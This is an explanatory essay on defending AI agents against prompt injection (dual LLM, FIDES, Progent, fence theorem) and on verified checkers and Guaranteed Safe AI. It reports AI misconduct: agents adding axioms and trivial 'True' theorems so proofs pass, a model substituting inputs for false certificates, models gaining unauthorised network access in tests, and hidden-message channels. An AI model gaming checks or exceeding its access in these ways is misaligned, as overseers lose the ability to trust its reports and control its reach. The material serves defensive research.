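Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise the latest emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Bob. One of the emails is from an attacker, Eve, and contains an instruction to forward Alice's newest email to Eve's address. In the usual design, one model reads everything and chooses each tool call in turn. If it follows Eve's instruction, the software forwards the email.

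*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system's design must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees, and each limits the tasks an agent can do.

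| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
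| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the outside text | Change what the reading model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model words its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query, but not the reply |

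For Alice's request, a plan fixed in advance might look like this:

```
emails  = read_emails(project)
summary = summarise(emails)
send_email(to = Bob, body = summary)
```

Eve's email arrives after the plan is complete, so it can't add a step that sends anything to Eve, but it can still distort the summary that Bob receives. A fixed plan gives less protection when Alice asks the assistant to reply to Eve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden instruction could then make the assistant look up other sensitive information and encode it as invisible characters in the reply.

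Fixing every step in advance is also restrictive. The dual LLM pattern lets the planner, a model that never reads the emails, make decisions as it goes. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. Ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as `$summary`, and the planner sees only the name. When the planner issues a command to send `$summary` to Bob, the software inserts the text. Eve may cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary, but that model can't send email.

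Some requests depend on what an email contains. If Alice wants the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar whenever someone proposes one, the planner has to learn whether an email proposes a meeting. The software can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, then pass that answer to the planner. Eve can still get a bogus meeting into the calendar by making the answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction to forward emails.

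### Labelling data by source

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and passes it on to everything derived from that data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built this into an agent system at Microsoft called FIDES. One part of the label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and another can record who may read it. If the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted when either piece is, and only people who may read both pieces may read it:

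{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Alice, Bob, Dan} = {Alice, Bob}.

Nobody can tell reliably which part of its input a model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything it read. Before a tool call, ordinary code can then apply two rules:

1. The model must have chosen a consequential call on the basis of trusted data only.
2. Everyone who will receive the data must have permission to read it.

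If the planner reads Eve's email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the first rule blocks the forwarding. On its own, that rule would also block the legitimate message to Bob. FIDES therefore hides any result that would make the planner's context untrusted and stores it under a name, as in the dual LLM pattern. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that keeping the planner's context trusted allows more flexible control. The planner can then decide to email Bob from Alice's request alone, and the rules can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message.

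Unlike ASIDE's rotation of data tokens, the rules in FIDES take effect whatever the weights are, because fixed code propagates the labels and applies the rules. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. If an assistant visits one public website when Alice has a meeting and another when she doesn't, the sites' owners could learn something about her calendar even though neither request contains any of it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action once the agent has read anything confidential.

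### Rules for each call

Alice might also ask her assistant to do the tasks in Bob's email "To do this week". The instructions are then part of the outside text, so the assistant can't fix a full plan before reading it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) work through a similar case in *Progent*. Their system checks every tool call against a list of rules about tools and arguments, and refuses any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, and in Alice's case they would allow only a search for Bob's email.

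Suppose Bob's email asks for a summary of Alice's recent emails, posted to her on Slack, the messaging service. The rule-writing model proposes new rules that allow the assistant to read those emails, look up Alice's Slack name and post a message. If P is the old set of rules, P′ the new one, and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, the update is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Progent treats a proposed rule change as a narrowing if it allows only tool calls that were already allowed, and as an expansion otherwise. Because the rules are simple logical conditions, an SMT solver (a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together) can decide which it is. Progent applies narrowings automatically, such as a rule that Slack messages may go only to Alice, and holds expansions for approval. If an email from Eve leads the rule-writing model to propose a rule that allows sending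 email to Eve, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval, whatever the agent or the rule-writing model does.

For agents with a narrow job, people can write many of the rules in advance. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied three benchmarks for such agents and found that fixed rules could enforce 74% of the stated requirements. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks. One requirement is that an airline's agent must not help with a booking once the passenger has flown any part of it. When the requirements appeared only in the prompt, the agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations without reducing the number of completed tasks. They sometimes increased that number,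 perhaps because the model can see from a refusal what to correct.

The result depends on someone having stated the requirement exactly. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% gave no verifiable requirement. The rest were all for agents with a narrow job, where exact conditions are easier to find.

### The fence theorem

A stricter approach is to take away all of the agent's tools once it has read outside text. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves what this achieves. The proof first needs a definition of security. Requiring that nothing Eve receives ever depends on Alice's data would be too strict, because Alice may want her assistant to answer meeting requests with her availability.

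Dongol instead compares the assistant with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never obeys outside text. A leak consists of two runs in which Eve sends the same messages and Alice's secrets differ, and Eve observes a difference. The assistant is relatively secure if

every pair of secrets that Eve can tell apart using the assistant is a pair that she can also tell apart using the reference agent.

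Eve may send different messages to the reference agent. If an injected instruction makes the assistant send Alice's calendar, that isn't a leak in this sense when an honest meeting request would have produced the same calendar. It is a leak if the instruction makes the assistant add a password reset code, because the plan never sends one.

The monitor raises a fence by withdrawing a set of tools in the same step in which it allows the first untrusted read. The theorem states that the assistant is relatively secure for every plan, whichever texts its model treats as instructions, under these conditions:

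- Each injected instruction asks for a single call to one of the withdrawn tools.
- No later input gives those tools back.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, although the attacker may choose the schedule.

The proof matches the two agents step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no outside text to follow, so the two agents behave identically. After it, the monitor silently refuses each injected call while the reference agent waits. The same monitor checks the plan's own steps for both agents and gives them the same answers, so Eve sees the same messages from both. The theorem covers runs that end, and Dongol extends it to endless ones if the model can't keep following injections forever. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked every one.

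Three small examples show why the timing matters. In each, the plan itself calls a lock that withdraws the tool for sending messages.

| Example | Order of steps | What an injected message can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle fence | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Data already in memory, for instance from an earlier session |
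| Early fence | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |

The middle fence can leak data even though the agent locks the tool before it reads the secret. Until the tool is locked, the model can obey the email and send whatever the agent already remembers. An automatic fence prevents this because it leaves no gap before the lock.

A fence on outgoing email would stop Eve, but it would also stop the assistant from sending Bob the summary. The theorem doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent loses the tool too. By this definition, a monitor that refuses every call is perfectly secure, so developers have to check separately that the assistant can still do its job. A fence works well when Alice only wants to see the summary on her own screen. An assistant that handles one email after another can get its tools back at the start of a new session, with an empty context. If it gets them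 back while an old email is still in the context, the model can follow instructions in that email.

Alice could also approve messages herself. Dongol shows that the form of approval matters. If her approval permits the next message whatever it contains, an injected message can go out first, carrying private data and using up the approval. If she approves the exact text, only that text can be sent. Even then, someone who times the messages can sometimes learn whether the private data equals the approved reply.

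The theorem assumes that the system around the model has seven properties:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change its steps.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor, which handles one request at a time.
- Outside text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see.
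- The attacker sees neither the monitor's state nor the effects of the agent's internal steps. Showing Alice a reply must not load an image from Eve's server, for example.
- A new session erases everything the model kept from outside text.
- The attacker can't write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers therefore doesn't count as one.

The theorem doesn't cover several dangers. An injection could delete Alice's files without leaking anything. A search engine that Eve runs could choose its answers after seeing the query, which may contain Alice's data. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan. It excludes a model that decides when to obey based on a secret, since the timing of its actions could then carry information. The theorem therefore covers a model that can be tricked, but gives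 weaker assurance about one that has learned to leak.

### Tests and lost tasks

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, where attackers hide instructions in the data. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, the benchmark counted three successes, but the researchers inspected these and judged that none was a real breach. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

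| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks without rules and 42% with them, and FIDES completed 50%. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o making mistakes with the stored names. OpenAI's o1 did better, completing 68% of the travel tasks. Today's models would probably reduce this part of the loss further, but they can't complete tasks that the rules forbid. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent.

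Shi and colleagues report a much smaller effect on task completion. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it.

| How the system handled rule changes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Kept the first set of rules throughout | 2.5% |
| Approved every expansion automatically | 1.0% |
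| Had a person review the first rules and every expansion | 0% |

The 1.0% measures how well the rule-writing model chose its rules and ignored the injections. It doesn't test Progent's guarantee, because nobody refused an expansion. The guarantee applies in the last row, where only 6% of updates were expansions that needed a decision. On a second benchmark, ASB, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions so close to those of legitimate tools that Shi and colleagues doubt a person could have told them apart.

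Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a company that develops security tools for agents, repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, on eight tasks from each of three environments. Over three runs, Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The weak model also wrote the rules, which may explain why so many more tasks failed than in the original study. In the office environment no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the whole reduction in attacks came from the other two environments.

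They also wrote an attack for someone who knows how Progent works. It presents the harmful action as a necessary, already authorised step so that the rule-writing model might permit it. Only 2.6% of these attacks succeeded, but the researchers suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the test may be weak evidence of how Progent would perform against a skilled attacker. CaMeL, a system that runs a program written from the user's request and tracks the source of every value, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to the same paper.

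These numbers come mostly from attacks that predate the defence, which is a weak test. But with fixed rules, Eve has to reach her goal through calls the rules allow, for example by planting a misleading summary for Bob, instead of finding a wording that gets past a filter. None of these systems prevents misleading summaries, because they control actions and not what a text leads its reader to believe.

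### What remains trusted

The planner is still a language model, so even if it reads only Alice's request and Eve can't influence it, it may misunderstand Alice or choose the wrong recipient. Dongol leaves the planner's correctness outside the theorem. The network is therefore outside the trusted computing base for preventing a stranger's text from causing a forbidden call, but inside it for ensuring that the assistant does what Alice asked. A planner that has learned to deceive could write a harmful plan from a harmless request, and fixing the plan in advance or quarantining the reader would not help. Rules that people had already written would still apply, as would limits on who may receive the data.

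The labels come from people and software outside the model, and a wrong label at the source makes every later check wrong. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes text from a web page into a request, and the system treats that text as the user's own words. They also report that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that someone forgot to label. Progent's default is safer, because it refuses any call that no rule covers.

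If a person must approve the assistant's actions, that person becomes part of the trusted system. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire people into agreeing, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that a message is much harder to review through a voice interface than on a screen. Even a careful reader won't notice data hidden in invisible characters. Progent makes few requests, which helps, but a request to let the assistant send email will often look reasonable because many ordinary tasks need it.

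Finally, someone has to configure the system so that the network's actions actually pass through the monitor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the incidents. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

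In these cases, the models attacked targets because the tests required it, not because someone had hidden instructions in a document, and the missing network barrier let them reach real targets. Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't remove the access, so the tests failed Anderson's first demand. Checking from inside the test environment whether an outside address could be reached would probably have exposed the mistake before any model ran.

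Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it describes as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A working barrier would have contained both alignment problems without fixing them. The same barrier would not have helped in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Containing it would have required a narrower rule, such as a list of the addresses it could contact.

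## Checking a network's outputs with verified components

The rules in the previous section control which tools an agent can use and who receives its messages. For some outputs, a program can also check the content. If a network answers that 8,051 is 83 times 97, one multiplication confirms it, and nobody needs to know how the network found the factors. The network's size and opacity don't matter as long as the checker is small and correct.

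Engineers have applied this pattern to the movements of machines and to software. The most ambitious proposals apply it to an AI system's effects on the world.

### A backup controller for the brakes

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a design with three parts. A high-performance controller, which nobody has proved safe, normally runs the machine. A safe controller performs a simple action, such as braking. A monitor selects which controller runs the machine. According to *GURU* (2026), the idea goes back to a 2001 paper by Sha, and engineers have since used it in flight control and spacecraft under the name of runtime assurance.

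Suppose a neural network is driving a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the safe controller only brakes. Engineers know that the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, the car stops within v²/10 metres, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

The monitor checks the car every tenth of a second, and until the next check the network may do anything. If the engine can add at most 2 metres per second every second, the worst case is that the car travels 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs 40.80 metres to stop. The monitor therefore leaves the network in charge only if the obstacle is at least

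2.01 + 40.80 = 42.81 metres

away. Suppose the distance is 45 metres and the network accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check the car is 42.99 metres from the obstacle, but because it is moving faster, the threshold has risen to 43.65. The monitor hands over to the brakes, and the car stops with about 2.2 metres to spare.

The proof is by induction. Whenever the monitor leaves the network in control, braking at the next check will still stop the car in time, so the car never reaches a point where braking is too late. Unlike the proofs about ACAS Xu, this one doesn't depend on the network's weights.

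A shield corrects individual actions instead of replacing the controller. One way to build it uses a control barrier function, a number h that must never fall below zero. For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle. The shield lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h may fall by at most h metres per second, the permitted acceleration is

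a ≤ 5 · (h/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second and 68 metres from the obstacle, this limit is 2, so the shield does not restrict the network. At 60 metres the limit is 0, at 50 metres it is −2.5, and at 40 metres it is −5, which is full braking. If the network's output exceeds the limit, the shield substitutes the limit. The shield intervenes earlier than the monitor but more gently. The formula assumes continuous control, so a computer that acts at intervals needs an extra margin. Tran and colleagues used the same kind of function to steer language models, but they had to learn the boundary from examples, while here it follows from the physics of braking.

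Both designs have drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that such filters must solve an optimisation problem while the machine is running, and can make its controls switch rapidly back and forth (chatter). Simplex lets the network operate only where engineers can certify the backup controller.

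The guarantee also depends on the assumptions about the car and the road. On ice that limits braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car in the example would hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. If the engineers assumed ice everywhere, the brakes would engage 104 metres from every obstacle, and the network would hardly ever control the car in city traffic.

The monitor also needs the obstacle's position, which often comes from another neural network. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that such a network report its uncertainty, and output "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was built for, so that the rest of the system can respond. This doesn't help when the network is wrong but reports low uncertainty. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and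 Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may learn to classify pedestrians as red lights, and no test of stopping would reveal the mistake, because the car should stop for both. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights, a shield that enforces its rules perfectly will let the ambulance drive at pedestrians.

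### Programs that come with a proof

When a network writes software, it can also be required to supply a proof. Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq provide a language for stating theorems and writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Finding a proof may take a model days of trial and error, but the kernel only has to check the result, and it rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says that it is much harder for a model to cheat a kernel than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

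The kernel checks only the theorem that someone stated. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, a test of AI agents on verified software, give this requirement for a bank's program as an example:

if account *id* does not exist in ledger L, then balance(id, create(id, L)) = 0.

In words, a new account starts empty. A program that erased the whole ledger before adding the new account would also satisfy this requirement, and the kernel would accept a proof that it does. A second requirement, that creating an account leaves the others unchanged, would exclude that program.

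The checker must also take the question from the user, not from the model. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026), a language model proposed answers to physics problems and ordinary code checked them. In one problem, two orbiting objects had fixed masses of 36 and 29 times the sun's, and the model was asked to verify that their "chirp mass", which is calculated from the two masses, was 50, when it is actually 28.1. In the first design, the model passed the masses to the checker, so it could substitute a pair whose chirp mass was 50 and get a certificate for the wrong objects. The model obtained a false certificate in 10 of 15 trials on problems like this. When the checker read the fixed values from the original request and did the calculation itself, there were no false certificates in 80 trials across five fields of science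 and engineering.

### What a verified program now costs

People have been able to verify software for decades but have rarely done so, because the proofs "must be written by hand" (*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, 2026). The first version of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should, took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert, directing many AI agents, moved the compiler's core from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. Porting is easier than starting from nothing, since the Rocq version already contained the right theorems and the ideas for proving them.

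In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), two researchers at MIT, verified xv6, a small operating system kernel, in 102 days. They started without existing proofs and built their own framework in that time, with Claude Code agents writing most of the proof. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

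Other results show where agents still struggle. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) found that agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 tasks that required a proof about existing software. Ye and colleagues (August 2026) asked agents to write both the code and the proofs for 43 whole projects, and the best agent finished 27. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that their agents were good at proofs but poor at inventing the abstractions that keep a large proof manageable, so the researchers had to supply these themselves.

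When proofs are easy to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what the theorems should state. The main theorem about xv6 covers what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything, or that one program can't leak data to another. It assumes that the processor model is accurate, and the project also found an error in the existing model.

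Agents can also weaken what they are supposed to prove. One agent missed a bug in the function it was working on, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's system automatically lists every axiom on which the main theorem depends, so such an addition is easy to spot. A wrong theorem statement is harder to detect. In the CompCert port, agents had translated 1,091 theorem statements as "True", which is trivial to prove, and the software still built without errors. Other agents caught this by comparing the translation with the Rocq original, but a newly written program has no original.

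### Why no rulebook approves every safe program

Suppose an AI submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must decide from the code whether each one may run. A program is safe if it never performs some forbidden operation, such as unlocking a vault. The gatekeeper can approve a program only if it has a certificate, meaning finite evidence of safety that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no such gatekeeper approves every safe program and no unsafe one.

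The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever finishes. For any computation C, the AI can write a program that runs C silently and opens the safe if C finishes, so the program is safe to run exactly when C runs forever. With a perfect rulebook, anyone could settle whether C finishes by running C while searching for a certificate that the program is safe, because eventually either C would finish or the search would find a certificate. But Turing proved that no method settles the halting problem for every computation, so a perfect rulebook can't exist.

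One such program looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. Whether the program is safe depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved when the paper appeared. Pérez-Acle also shows that for any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, we can write a safe program that the rulebook doesn't approve. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. Approval would therefore make the program unsafe, so the rulebook can't approve it, the search never ends, and the safe stays shut.

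A time limit makes the question decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. A program could run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrived well before the limit would be wrong.

A gatekeeper can still be useful, because it doesn't have to reach the right verdict on every program. Let P be the set of all safe programs, O the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to approve, and A the ones that it does approve. It does its job if

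O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

So A may leave out many safe programs, as long as it contains the required ones and nothing unsafe. The programs that Rust's compiler accepts form one such set, and Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which approves only the extensions to an operating system's kernel that it can prove safe. If the gatekeeper refuses an AI's program, the AI can often rewrite it in a form the gatekeeper can check.

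The awkward cases also seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all of them. The Goldbach program passed the same kind of test even after a million steps. Short trial runs may therefore catch careless mistakes, but they are a poor defence against an AI that is trying to get a harmful program approved.

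### Guaranteed Safe AI

Opening a safe is an operation that a rule can name. Harm usually depends on what happens after the program has acted, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework that includes those effects. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
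- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In its strongest forms, the certificate establishes that

Pr(the system violates the specification, according to m) ≤ ε for every m in M.

Here M is a set of possible world models and ε is the acceptable risk. The braking example fits this form. M contains every combination of car and road in which the brakes and engine stay within the stated limits, and the specification is that the car doesn't hit the obstacle. The induction serves as the verifier, and ε is 0. M must include the real road, but it doesn't have to describe any particular road accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker certificates, such as a risk estimate that becomes reliable only with enough computing power.

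They prefer certificates to tests partly because a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only there.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple compares an unsafe AI to uranium inside a containment vessel. The AI would stay isolated and release only designs or programs with proofs attached. A design could still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 designs met the requirements equally well, the AI's choice among them could encode 10 bits. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes also requiring a proof that no other answer meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit.

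In Dalrymple's example, the specification for a protective mask would give its cost, weight and efficiency, followed by perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as having the smoothest possible shape, so that only one design is correct. Dalrymple guesses that roughly 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify this tightly. Having only one correct design stops the AI from hiding anything in it, but the specification can still be incomplete. If nobody listed a limit on toxic materials, the correct design could be toxic.

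### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA funds a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these methods. Nora Ammann recently took over from Dalrymple as its director. When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified gatekeepers.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that AI has progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million set aside for machine-learning work into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple had explained this decision in ARIA's interview of November 2025, saying that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making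 society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. One candidate project is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

Dalrymple is more pessimistic about agreement, telling The Cognitive Revolution that a plan for everyone to slow down is no longer viable, partly because of China's reported effort to make its own advanced chips. This matters for the original argument because a gatekeeper constrains only the developers who use it. The new plan depends much less on other people's restraint, since a verified firewall protects a power grid even if the attacker's AI has no safeguards.

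### Who checks the model and the specification

Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that a proof applies to a model of the world and not to the world itself. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one of the main essays that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* responds to, Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, where the guarantee covered the software's internal design but not the landing.

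The reply is that a model can be imprecise and still be true. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee. While the system runs, a monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if they diverge. This answer works well where engineers know which quantities matter and can measure them in time. On the icy road, though, a monitor that can check the model's predictions about the brakes only during braking would detect an error too late.

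Dickson also argues that AI will help most with proving, while the hardest work is modelling and specification. Experience with xv6 supports this, at least for now. Ammann accepts that trust increasingly rests on the specifications and assumptions, and the programme funds tools to help people write and audit them. Dalrymple imagines thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists using AI to help audit a shared model of established science.

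Some specification errors can be caught mechanically. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But that method finds contradictions, so it would not have flagged the bank's requirement about new accounts, which was consistent. An AI could look for surprising programs that satisfy a specification, such as the one that erases the ledger, but a person would still have to notice that something was wrong.

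Dickson doubts that anyone will build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine, because predicting what a virus does to a body is too complex. The reply suggests checking a stricter condition instead, similar to the one for SQL injection. A verifier would compare every protein that a virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any sequence whose proteins might let it into a cell. This would also exclude some useful gene therapies. The reply acknowledges that this check is beyond current abilities. The check would cover infection but not every other way a DNA sequence could do harm.

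Supporters and critics of Guaranteed Safe AI disagree less than they first appear to about harms that nobody can formalise. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, and for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The approach is meant for fields with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Its supporters hope that many narrow systems will together cover much of the economy.

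### Narrow outputs and open-ended advice

The guarantee gets weaker as an output's effects depend more on how people respond to it.

| Output | What a checker can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A car's acceleration | The car can still stop, if the brakes and sensors work as assumed | Whether the sensors have missed something |
| A program with a proof | The stated property holds for every input | Whether users need a different property |
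| A design for a mask | It meets every listed requirement, according to the world model | Harms that the list leaves out |
| Advice about an investment | The figures match the records | Whether the advice misleads |

Suppose a network advises a customer to buy a fund. Ordinary code can confirm that the fund returned 9% last year and charges a 1.5% fee. The network could still mislead the customer using only true sentences, by leaving out the four bad years before the good one or by describing the risk in words that this customer is likely to misunderstand. To rule this out, a verifier would need a model of what the customer will believe after reading the advice and a definition of what the customer ought to believe, and nobody has either. The bank could restrict the network to showing a fixed set of checked figures for every fund. The customer could rely on those figures but would have to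 decide without advice.

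## Statistical assurance in aviation and road vehicles

The backup brakes in the previous section come with a proof because engineers know how fast a car can slow down. Most of what airliners and cars do has no such proof. Regulators often accept statistical assurance instead, which is a bound on a failure rate that engineers infer from tests or operation under stated conditions. If statistical assurance is good enough for aircraft, it might be good enough for neural networks.

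### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that any failure that would destroy an aircraft be "extremely improbable". Their guidance interprets this as less than one failure per billion flight hours on average, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. When regulators chose the number, airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

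10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹.

Engineers can often meet this target for hardware by adding redundant parts, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If two pumps each fail independently in one flight hour in 100,000, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are there from the start, and that it fails when an input reaches one of them. Two copies of a program that receive that input fail together.

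The aviation industry therefore relies on a standard called DO-178C instead of assigning failure rates to conventional software. The standard's demands on the development process depend on how much damage a failure could do. Software whose failure could destroy the aircraft must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them. Much of the work concerns traceability, which means linking every requirement to its tests and to the code that implements it. Engineers must justify or remove any code that no requirement explains.

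Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is below 800 feet with its landing gear up. The code contains a line such as this:

```c
if (altitude < 800 && gear_up) sound_warning();
```

At the strictest level, tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here, one with both conditions true and two with a different condition false in each.

This process makes coding errors rare, but it can't correct a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight control software followed its specification, which let it push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly based on readings from one faulty sensor.

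A neural network satisfies the literal rules of such a process too easily. The code that runs it consists mostly of multiplications and additions, which engineers can trace to the requirement "multiply these matrices". A ReLU has one branch, which two tests can cover. This tracing and testing provides no information about the 13,000 weights of an ACAS Xu network, which determine its advice and were not derived from a requirement by any engineer.

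### The rule of three

If process can't provide the assurance, engineers could try to measure the failure rate directly. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and its failures are independent. The probability that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

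After 1,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 failures per 1,000 hours, because at any higher rate a failure-free run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Bringing the bound down to 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit.

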